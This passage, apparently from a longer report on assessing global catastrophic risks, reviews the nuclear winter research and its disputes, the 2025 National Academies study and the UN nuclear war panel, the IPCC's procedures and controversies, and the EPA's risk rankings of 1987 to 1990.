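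Sagan also argued that a country could destroy its enemy in a first strike, suffer little retaliation, and still ruin itself, because smoke from the enemy's cities would spread over the attacker's farmland (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Scientists later named this self-assured destruction. Edward Teller, who had helped to found Livermore, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that smoke might cool the climate, but he thought there were too many uncertainties to know how much.

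The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, which Edward Teller co-wrote, handled uncertainty by assuming the worse case, but in the 1980s he treated doubt about nuclear winter as a reason to draw no conclusion. He was right that the estimates were shaky, and the first ones turned out too high. But an uncertain estimate can also be too low, and a government that waits for certainty about a disaster of this size is in effect assuming that it won't happen.

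### What the committees of the 1980s found

The Defense Department asked the academy for a second study, which appeared in 1985. The committee again assumed that the two sides would use about half of their weapons, this time 6,500 megatons. It took 180 million tonnes of smoke as its central case but thought the true figure might be anywhere from 20 million to 650 million. Because that range was so wide, it reported a clear possibility, rather than a forecast, of severe effects over much of the northern hemisphere's land, unless the uncertain quantities turned out near the less harmful end of their ranges or it had overlooked something that would make the effects milder.

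That committee's statement of task limited it to the atmosphere. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international federation of scientific academies and unions, was free to go further. It brought together about 300 scientists from some 30 countries, including the Soviet Union, and published one volume on physics and climate and another on ecology and farming. The second volume changed the field more, because it suggested that hunger would probably kill more people than the bombs. Many would die in countries that no bomb had hit. Crops can fail after a modest drop in temperature during the growing season, and countries that import food or fertiliser would lose those supplies.

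The UN General Assembly asked for its own study in December 1985. The 1988 report confirmed that the climatic effects of nuclear war would put all countries in extreme danger, even those far from the explosions, according to Diaz-Maurin's *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (2024). Ross concludes that the large studies of the decade moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing but still supported the general prediction of a worldwide disaster. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the civilian National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a better model that included oceans and winds. They also found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn.

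American policy hardly changed. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress in 1985 that the possible effects on climate "only strengthen" the existing aim of preventing nuclear war, and the government continued its military build-up. Soviet leaders seem to have been more receptive. Ross writes that Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. After the Cold War ended, most researchers turned to other subjects.

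Sagan's reputation on the subject also suffered. When Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disturb the Asian monsoon. Most of the smoke stayed below about 6 kilometres and had little effect outside the region. Scattered oil fires in a desert are a poor model of a burning city, but the episode showed that even a large amount of smoke must rise above the weather to have widespread effects.

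### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock revived the subject in 2007 by studying a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan drop 100 bombs about the size of the Hiroshima bomb on each other's cities. They estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and cool the world by more than 1 °C on average for several years. A war between the United States and Russia could still make the world as cold as in the last Ice Age, although both countries had far fewer weapons than in the 1980s. In 2022 a team that included both men estimated that hunger would kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Two billion people is about a quarter of humanity, so even the regional war would count as a global catastrophe under almost any threshold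 in use.

All of these figures start from an estimate of soot, which comes from a chain of multiplications:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises above the weather

If a bomb burns 13 square kilometres of a city, roughly the area that burned in Hiroshima, and 100 kilograms of fuel burn on every square metre, the fire consumes 1.3 million tonnes of fuel. If 2% of that becomes soot, each city produces 26,000 tonnes, and 100 cities produce 2.6 million tonnes. If 40% of the soot rises above the weather, about 1 million tonnes reach the stratosphere.

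If all four numbers were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result could be as high as 17 million tonnes or as low as 65,000. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a more typical overall error would be a factor of four either way, giving a range from 250,000 to 4 million tonnes. The difference between those amounts matters greatly for farming.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons design laboratory, published a study of the same Indian–Pakistani war. They criticised earlier work for assuming how high the soot would rise. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke in detail, then fed the results into a climate model. When they started with the older assumption of 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as Robock. Their own fire simulations produced a similar amount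 of soot, 3.7 million tonnes, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it, so the cooling was much smaller. They added that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions gave no reason to expect anything worse.

The two sides largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do, and fairly closely about how much soot the fires would produce. They disagree about how much of that soot would reach the stratosphere.

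Robock and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city. A dense city might produce a firestorm, in which many fires merge and the heat drives a powerful column of smoke upwards. Hinge, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Los Alamos model seems unable to reproduce the fires in Hiroshima, Dresden and Hamburg. A post on the same forum, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, adds that other researchers can't easily get the data and code to check the calculation. Forum posts are weak evidence on a technical point, but Los Alamos could answer both complaints by publishing more.

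Water vapour in a plume also pushes the smoke higher, because it releases heat when it condenses. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps at Berkeley found that firestorm plumes need this extra heat to reach the stratosphere. A model with dry air would therefore underestimate how high the soot rises. But the moisture can also turn to rain and wash some of the soot out.

### The academy tries again in 2025

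Congress had already told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in the defence act for fiscal 2021, to commission a third academy study. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons and runs the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, so the sponsor had a stake in the subject. The National Academies published the study, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. Robock had called it "way overdue" the previous autumn.

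Most of the 15 members were specialists in climate, ecology, fire, farming or health. One was Susan Solomon, a chemist known for explaining the ozone hole. Three members worked at Department of Energy laboratories, including one at Livermore. The committee heard from both camps, including Robock and Toon on one side and Reisner and others from the weapons laboratories on the other.

The study had two phases. Only members with security clearances took part in the first, which reviewed secret information on how to calculate what nuclear explosions and the fires they start would put into the air. The second phase used no secret material and covered everything from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee considered how smoke would affect harvests, but it did not consider how radiation would affect people who ate the food, because Congress and the statement of task had excluded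 fallout.

The committee described four scenarios. The largest is a war involving two major powers and 2,000 warheads. The second involves 400 warheads, and the third involves two regional powers and 150 warheads. In the fourth, someone detonates a single weapon. For the three wars, the committee assumed, as the studies of 1975 and 1985 had, that each country would fire half of its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others.

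It then divided the path from an explosion to its effects on society into six stages:

1. Governments decide how many weapons to use, and on what.
2. The explosions start fires. Nobody knows how well modern cities would burn, because building materials have changed since 1945 and flattened buildings burn differently from standing ones. It is also unclear whether firefighters could do anything.
3. The smoke rises. Its height depends on the heat of the fire and the state of the air.
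4. The climate responds. Sunlight falls at once and rainfall changes within two weeks. The land cools quickly, while changes in the ocean could last for decades after the smoke had gone.
5. Plants and animals suffer. In the worst cases, the light available to marine life falls by up to 50%. Biologists have studied gradual warming in great detail, but they can't get the effects of sudden cooling by running those studies backwards.
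6. People lose food, trade and medical care, and react in ways that are hard to predict.

The committee judged that scientists understand the climate stage fairly well but know much less about the fires, the ecosystems and human behaviour. Uncertainty also accumulates from one stage to the next, as in the soot calculation above. The committee noted that governments most need to know about the stages that researchers understand least.

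The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any of its four war scenarios. It gave no figure, for example, for how much the world would cool after a war with 400 warheads. This was largely because, under its statement of task, its job was mostly to review current understanding and the available tools. But it could still have set out the published estimates for wars of each size and said how much it trusted them. Its 1985 predecessor had worse models but gave a central estimate and a range for smoke.

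Members went slightly further at a webinar to launch the study. They said that only the larger wars were likely to put enough material into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, while the effects of a smaller one would depend on circumstances, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. They also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, such as a war in which a country fires everything it has. That advice is reasonable for planning for the most likely war but less convincing as an approach to tail risk, because the most extreme war could also do by far the most harm, and the committee itself accepted that the real number of explosions could be considerably higher than in its scenarios.

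The committee's main recommendation was that government agencies organise a series of model comparisons, in which several teams would run their models with identical inputs, such as the same city, fuel and wind. Any differences in the results would then have to come from the models. Climate scientists have made such comparisons for decades. The committee did not say which of its many recommendations should come first. According to Exchange Monitor, it also wanted the NNSA and other agencies to fund some of the research at the NNSA's laboratories. These may be the best places for the research, but work done there will not reassure sceptics.

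In 2023, 40 years after the *Science* paper, another academy committee found that the US Defense Department's models of nuclear war focus on immediate effects and military objectives, and give only "a partial accounting of the consequences".

### Do the findings follow the employer?

Ross, a doctoral student in history at Georgetown University, attributes the dispute to where the scientists work. He argues that those at universities and civilian laboratories generally find that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while those at weapons laboratories generally find that it would not. In his view, the weapons laboratories have an interest in this finding, because the case for the weapons they design is weaker if a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it. He adds that the weapons scientists do not work with the civilian teams, who learn about the laboratories'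 research from conference talks and publications.

Some of the evidence supports him. The fiercest critics of nuclear winter in the 1980s came from Livermore, and the main recent study to find mild effects came from Los Alamos. Christopher Yeaw, who worked at a research institute that US Strategic Command sponsors, told the academy committee that Russia and China should not get the impression that America was "self-deterred" by fear of the environmental effects. Diaz-Maurin reports that Robock took this to mean that the nuclear establishment had an interest in playing the effects down.

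The pattern is less consistent than Ross suggests. The Livermore study of the 1980s found cooling, though not freezing, and stressed the uncertainties. The milder forecast of 1986 came from a civilian centre. In 2020 another Livermore team, led by Benjamin Wagman, found that the climate effects of a war between India and Pakistan depended on how much fuel the cities contained. With little fuel, the smoke soon washed out, but with a lot, it rose high and cooled the climate for several years. Researchers trying to protect the weapons budget would probably not have published the second result. The Los Alamos team also confirmed Robock's climate calculation, the part of his work that a hostile laboratory might have been expected to attack.

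Part of the split may simply reflect expertise. Weapons laboratories have long experience of modelling blast and fire, while university teams know more about climate, so each side may trust the part of the problem it understands and doubt the other part. So few teams work on the problem that a handful of papers could also create an apparent pattern by chance.

Ross relies heavily on a remark by Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, who told the committee that scientists should be "very even handed" when they discuss the implications for national security. Ross takes this as a preference for moderate estimates regardless of the evidence. It might equally be an ordinary plea for balance, and one unscripted answer can't establish a whole laboratory's position.

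The civilian scientists also have aims, as Ross accepts. Robock told Diaz-Maurin that he expected a new UN report to speed up the adoption of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Robock's aims do not make his climate model wrong, any more than Reisner's salary makes his fire model wrong. A scientist's employer is a good reason to check the work, and the obvious check here is to make both sides publish their code and simulate the same fire.

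### The UN panel

In 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War through resolution 79/238, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*. Ireland and New Zealand had proposed a new assessment that year, and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security had been pressing the UN for one since 2015. The UN had published no comparable assessment since 1988.

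On 1 November 2024 the proposal passed in the Assembly's disarmament committee by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The final vote on 24 December was 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. The United States abstained in November and did not vote in December.

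A British spokesperson agreed that nuclear war would be devastating and said, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that." This largely overlooks the effects on countries outside the war. Nuclear war would clearly be terrible for the countries that fight it, but whether 150 explosions in South Asia would also cause famine in Africa is a scientific question. The answer matters to governments that have no nuclear weapons and no say in their use.

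France and Britain reportedly tried to persuade other members of NATO to vote no, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, but none did. Germany, Italy, Canada and Norway voted in favour, while Poland, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Denmark abstained. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) records that participants at a meeting in June 2026 heard that the Nordic governments which abstained were worried that others would use such studies against NATO's policy of nuclear deterrence. It also describes models in which staple crops in the Nordic region fail almost completely for up to five years after a major war, so those governments would seem to have more reason than most to want the research.

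The UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025, from nominations by governments and a public call. They serve without pay, and the chair is Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists people with sharply different backgrounds, including Dubey of Los Alamos and Georgiy Stenchikov, who modelled nuclear winter in the Soviet Union in the 1980s and later worked with Robock. Zhao Wuwen comes from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons, and Sébastien Philippe comes from the Princeton group that campaigned for the panel.

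The table compares the panel with the academy study.

| | Academy study, 2025 | UN panel, due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Congress, then the NNSA and the academies | The General Assembly |
| Who pays | The NNSA | The UN provides support; states may contribute |
| Who chose the members | The academies | The Secretary-General |
| Secret information | Cleared members used it in the first phase | Only what states choose to share |
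| Fallout | Excluded | Included |
| New modelling | None | The panel may commission it |

The panel has a much wider question than the academy committee had. It can add deaths from radiation to deaths from hunger, and it can estimate the effects of a particular war, which the committee did not do. But the resolution sets no research budget, and good simulations of fire and climate need large computers and many months of work. The panel also can't order a weapons laboratory to hand over its code. The resolution gives governments no power to approve the panel's text, a power they do have in the UN's climate panel.

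The panel's best feature is probably that it includes both camps. If Dubey and Stenchikov could agree on a range for the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere, and explain what would put the true value at the high or low end, readers would learn more than they did from 40 years of rival papers. But because all 21 members have to sign one report, they may agree only that more research is necessary.

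The panel also has to persuade doubters that it has not already reached its conclusions. At its first meeting, in September 2025, it chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, as a deputy chair. He told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Even the studies with the worst results, which estimate more than 5 billion deaths, project many survivors. A government that dislikes the report will quote his remark, because he stated a conclusion before the research had begun.

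*Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a web page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists seven areas of research, including radiation, climate, farming and economics, each with its own working group. The full panel meets every three months. On 30 April 2026 it consulted diplomats, scientists and campaigners at UN headquarters in New York. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a friendly meeting in which speakers asked for openness and regular contact with outside experts, and urged the panel to listen to indigenous people and younger researchers. The report mentions nobody who argued that the climatic effects might be small. UNODA scheduled another session in Geneva for 18 September, and the panel was still working in November.

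The panel's report will go to the General Assembly in 2027. Ireland's representative called the panel a one-time effort, according to the United Nations' *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*, and the resolution does not provide for updating the report.

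## The climate panel as a model of periodic assessment, 1988 to 2026

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has completed six rounds of reports since 1988 and is working on a seventh, whereas the UN panel on nuclear war has one report to write. In each round, hundreds of unpaid scientists review the published research on how the climate is changing, what harm this does and how to limit it. The IPCC's member governments approve a summary of each report line by line. People who want similar panels for other risks often start from this design, though critics say it makes the worst outcomes easy to leave out.

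### Why governments kept control

In 1985 the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions called a meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria. The scientists warned that several gases besides carbon dioxide were adding to global warming, which would therefore come sooner than expected. The next year each organisation named two experts to an advisory group. Skodvin reports in *Origin and Design* that one observer likened the six to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Bert Bolin, the Swedish scientist who became the IPCC's first chair, said that many countries, especially poorer ones, did not trust assessments in which they had taken no part.

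The push for a body run by governments came from Washington. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had written to the US secretary of state to urge action on the Villach findings. Hecht and Tirpak, two American environmental officials, recall in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* that federal agencies could not agree on a reply. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a climate treaty. Most of the other agencies thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies, and the Department of Energy objected that government officials had not written the Villach report. All the agencies could accept a new assessment led by governments, some because it would "buy time". Allan (2014) writes in a literature review that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the science.

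Even if the IPCC was meant to delay action, its first report, published in 1990, led directly to negotiations, and 154 countries signed the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, thought that many officials had learned about the problem through their governments' membership of the IPCC and were more willing to negotiate as a result.

The expert panels on ozone follow a different model, in which scientists settle their own text and governments have no vote on the wording. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a general treaty in 1985 and on limits to CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Hecht and Tirpak credit a scientific assessment with helping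 to build that agreement. The protocol requires its members to review the limits at least every four years with advice from the expert panels.

The ozone panels are smaller than the IPCC and have a narrower job. They serve one treaty, about chemicals that a fairly small number of companies made and were able to replace. Climate policy affects almost every industry, so governments have much more reason to dispute an assessment's wording. But the ozone treaty shows that governments will sometimes act on an assessment they did not edit.

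### From outline to approval

At the start of a cycle, governments elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the work. Experts at a scoping meeting then draft an outline for each report, and governments approve it. Governments therefore have a large say in the question each report addresses, as the sponsor of an academy study does.

Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors, and the bureau selects from the nominees. It must consider region, gender, range of views and the mix of new and experienced authors. Each chapter has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Hicks and Ward (2013) counted 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributors of smaller pieces for one report on physical science.

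The authors do no new research for the report. They judge what others have published, and outsiders comment on their drafts. The dates that the IPCC set for a special report on cities show the sequence:

| Step | Dates |
|---|---|
| Bureau finishes selecting authors | 19 December 2024 |
| Authors meet for the first time | 10–15 March 2025 |
| Authors meet again | 21–25 July 2025 |
| Experts review the first draft | 17 October – 12 December 2025 |
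| Authors hold a third meeting | 12–16 January 2026 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 8 May – 3 July 2026 |
| Authors hold a fourth meeting | 3–7 August 2026 |
| Governments review the draft summary | 11 December 2026 – 5 February 2027 |
| Governments approve the summary and accept the report | 15–19 March 2027 |

A full assessment consists of three reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis. The cycle usually takes five to seven years.

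Governments accept the long chapters of a report as a whole, without debating the wording, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a session that lasts about five days. A delegate may object that a sentence is unclear, claims too much certainty or tells governments what to do. The report's authors reply and, if necessary, offer new wording, which has to remain consistent with the chapters. The session works by consensus, though a government that still disagrees can ask for its view to go on record. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, reports that governments have reworded some passages and removed others. The report's authors may afterwards change the chapters to match the summary, but IPCC rules allow few other changes (IPCC, 2024).

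About 120 governments attend these sessions, but only around 40 take an active part. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. *Politics of approval* describes how delegates often receive the final draft a day or even an hour before the session opens. This must favour countries that can send several specialists. Sessions also overrun, and delegates from poorer countries whose travel the IPCC pays for sometimes have to go home before the end, when governments are likely to be settling the hardest sentences.

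### Two scales for doubt

The IPCC expresses uncertainty on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, shows how the likelihood and confidence scales work together. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, with high confidence. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies in that range, so there could be up to a 34% chance that it lies outside. The high confidence reflects the several kinds of evidence that support the range. The very likely range went up to 5 °C, but the IPCC had only medium confidence in that upper limit because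 the evidence was weakest for the highest, most dangerous values.

Readers can easily confuse the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, mention a case in which the IPCC used both for the same claim. In 2007 it judged that people had "more likely than not" (a chance above 50%) contributed to an increase in intense tropical storms. In 2012 it had "low confidence" in the link, which readers could mistake for a denial.

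### Erring on the side of least drama

In a 2013 paper, Brysse and colleagues tested the common accusation that climate scientists exaggerate. They concluded that the scientists tend to understate instead, and called this habit "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one.

Sea level is the strongest example for critics who say the IPCC understates risk. In 2001 the panel projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. By the time of the 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models predicted. If the whole sheet broke up, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. The panel knew that its models of ice flow were unreliable. It could have published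 their results with warnings, collected rougher estimates, or presented its total as a probable minimum. It instead assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres.

The IPCC's projections at the time also left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, although frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

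Brysse and colleagues think scientists also learned caution from experience. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, told the researchers that both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

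The record is short and mixed. The IPCC's 1990 report overestimated warming and sea level rise, and its next three reports got temperature about right. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the NASA scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence for the theory that scientists err towards caution "weak tea". He thinks the sea level case shows a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning, and he points to scientists who willingly made dramatic forecasts, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. His first point is good, but the second doesn't settle much, because bold individuals can still produce a cautious joint report, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency towards caution is stronger in groups.

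The authors themselves chose to leave out faster ice flow, so the omission is evidence about scientists seeking agreement and does not show that governments weakened the text. The reason for the omission matters for the design of the panel, although it hardly matters to someone planning a sea wall, since the published range was too narrow either way.

### Climate Endgame and its critics

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers had neglected the chance that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. They cited computer searches of IPCC reports showing that warming of 3 °C or more got less coverage than its likelihood deserved, and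 that attention had shifted towards 2 °C and below. They attributed this to the temperature targets in the Paris Agreement of 2015, the culture of least drama and the need for consensus. They called for research on how famine, war and financial crisis might set one another off, and for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophic outcomes deserve study but accused the IPCC of overstating the risk. About half the mentions of emissions scenarios in its last two reports on impacts referred to the highest-emission pathways, which many researchers now consider implausible. Burgess and his colleagues preferred a scenario in which warming would very likely be 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100. They expected average incomes to more than double in most countries,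 even under pessimistic assumptions about growth. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to cruel policies, as when governments forcibly sterilised people out of fear of overpopulation.

Both criticisms could be right, because an impact study may assume too much coal use and leave out how a government might fall. The two sides also disagree less about temperature than they seem to, because the range Burgess and colleagues accept includes warming that *Climate Endgame* counts as extreme.

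In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that counting scenarios does not measure how well anyone has studied catastrophe. They listed five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.99^5, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

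That calculation assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five had to fail, the chance would be 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. The 99% is only an illustration. Nobody knows how many failures would have to happen at once, and that uncertainty seems a better argument for the research than the 5%.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's most damaging mistake was the claim, in its 2007 report on impacts, that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific basis. After an outcry, the IPCC and the UN asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall, but that the impacts report had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them.

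The IPCC created an executive committee to make decisions between sessions, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. At Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) also revised its rules on expert review and approval sessions. These were sensible changes, but a procedure for correcting errors is much more likely to catch a false statement than a danger that the authors left out, as they did with the ice sheets.

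### The seventh assessment and the American exit

The current cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when to publish its three main reports. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their joint progress every five years, and the next review, or global stocktake, concludes in November 2028. The scientists leading the work have proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028. According to the Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), governments normally approve a timetable in minutes. They have now failed to approve this one at six sessions in a row.

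Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in time for the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want to delay the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions until 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). China and Kenya have also asked for more time. Supporters of delay say a quick schedule shuts out researchers in poorer countries, who need longer to publish and must fit unpaid IPCC work around their jobs. Their opponents suspect that the oil producers want to hold the 2028 talks without fresh evidence. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) noted that both camps claimed to be defending inclusion.

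Nobody can prove a motive, and Kenya's representative, a climate scientist, described a real obstacle. But the least developed countries, which would presumably gain most from a slower process, as a group want the earlier date. Zambia suggested keeping that date, spacing out the reviews and giving poorer countries more help, which would address much of the objection.

The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on a timetable or a budget. Governments resumed it online and agreed on 4 December to a budget for 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). They postponed the decision on the timetable until their March 2027 meeting in Singapore. If they choose 2029, the stocktake will have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a few governments can delay an assessment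 until it is too late to be useful, even if they don't dispute its content.

The United States, which originally proposed a government-run panel, has left the IPCC. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal employees not to take part in the next report (Pulver, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*), and on 7 January 2026 the president ordered the country's withdrawal. American scientists can still contribute as individuals, but their government has given up its say over the assessments (Los Angeles Times, *Trump withdraws U.S. from 66 international organizations and treaties*, 2026). The United States was also the IPCC's biggest funder. The IPCC's trust fund, which pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel, depends entirely on voluntary contributions, so those countries may be affected first.

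### Who uses the reports, and who writes them

Hughes and colleagues think governments use the IPCC's findings partly because they helped produce them. An official who comments on a draft learns the science and feels some ownership of the result. How widely this happens within a government depends largely on its focal point, the official who links it to the IPCC. Most focal points work in environment or climate departments or in weather services, and some lack the staff or authority to involve the rest of the government.

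This account relies heavily on interviews with people who have worked for the IPCC or studied it, and nobody can observe how the same governments would have acted without the panel. The reports clearly supplied the shared evidence for the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement, and they are now a formal part of the stocktake. But other things also pushed governments, and Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, points to extreme weather in the United States and the success of the ozone agreement. The reports' effect on national policy is harder to see. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues noted that no country had policies compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

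Kari de Pryck, who studies the panel, suggested to Hughes and colleagues that a new body could let governments approve the outline and comment on drafts, but let the authors decide the final text. This arrangement would be close to the ozone model.

Formal participation by poorer countries has grown. Only half of the focal points in developing countries nominated authors for the 2007 assessment, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Just over half of the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment come from developing countries or economies in transition. But these counts overstate poorer countries' share of the work. Their authors often lack research assistants, reliable internet connections and access to journals. When meetings moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, bad connections cut some of them off completely. Others drop out as the work piles up but are still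 credited on the chapter.

The government of the co-chair from the richer country has usually paid for the office that supports each report, and Hughes and colleagues found that this co-chair's ideas and contacts tended to dominate as a result. Governments could fix that with money, but the gaps in the research will take longer to fill, because even a balanced team can assess only what somebody has studied, and researchers have published much less about poor countries than about rich ones.

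## Should experts or the public rank risks? The dispute of 1987 to 2006

In opinion polls in the mid-1980s, Americans ranked global warming last of 15 environmental risks. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered it one of the more serious threats to ecosystems and human welfare. In 1987 they compared the two sets of views and found that the agency's priorities matched the public's more closely than the staff's. Psychologists, lawyers and economists argued for the next two decades about whose ranking a government should follow.

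### Two lists at the EPA

Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, commissioned the staff ranking, *Unfinished Business*, because money was limited and he thought the worst problems might deserve it first. About 75 managers and experts ranked 31 problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, harm to ecosystems and harm to welfare, such as damage to materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings. In *EPA Journal* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the results with polls by the Roper Organization. The table gives some examples.

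| Problem | EPA staff | Public (rank out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste sites | Medium to low | High (1st) |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium to low | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4th) |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
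| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low (15th) |

The staff ranked waste sites low because few people live close enough to one to be harmed. The public seems to have known this, since 76% in the polls called chemical waste a most serious problem but only 16% thought any of it was near enough to threaten their own health. So ignorance can explain only part of the gap between the two rankings. Many people were worried for others or objected to something besides the number of deaths.

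Congress had written the public's worries into law. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, pointed out that about a dozen separate statutes left the EPA little freedom to move money from one problem to another.

The staff's list counted only the risk that remained under existing controls, so it did not show that this money was wasted. Waste sites may have ranked low partly because the EPA was already spending so much on them. An agency deciding where to spend its next dollar needs to know how much harm the dollar would prevent. Suppose that one hazard kills 1,000 people a year and costs $10 million for each death prevented, while another kills 100 and costs $1 million. The next $10 million would save one life if spent on the first hazard and ten if spent on the second.

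Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside advisers to check the ranking. Thirty-nine people from universities, state governments, industry and campaign groups produced the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). They praised the staff for trying but found the data poor and the categories muddled. The staff had based their 31 problems on the agency's laws and programmes, so they compared pollutants with sources of pollution and with groups of people, and left out habitat destruction. The advisers on health doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately.

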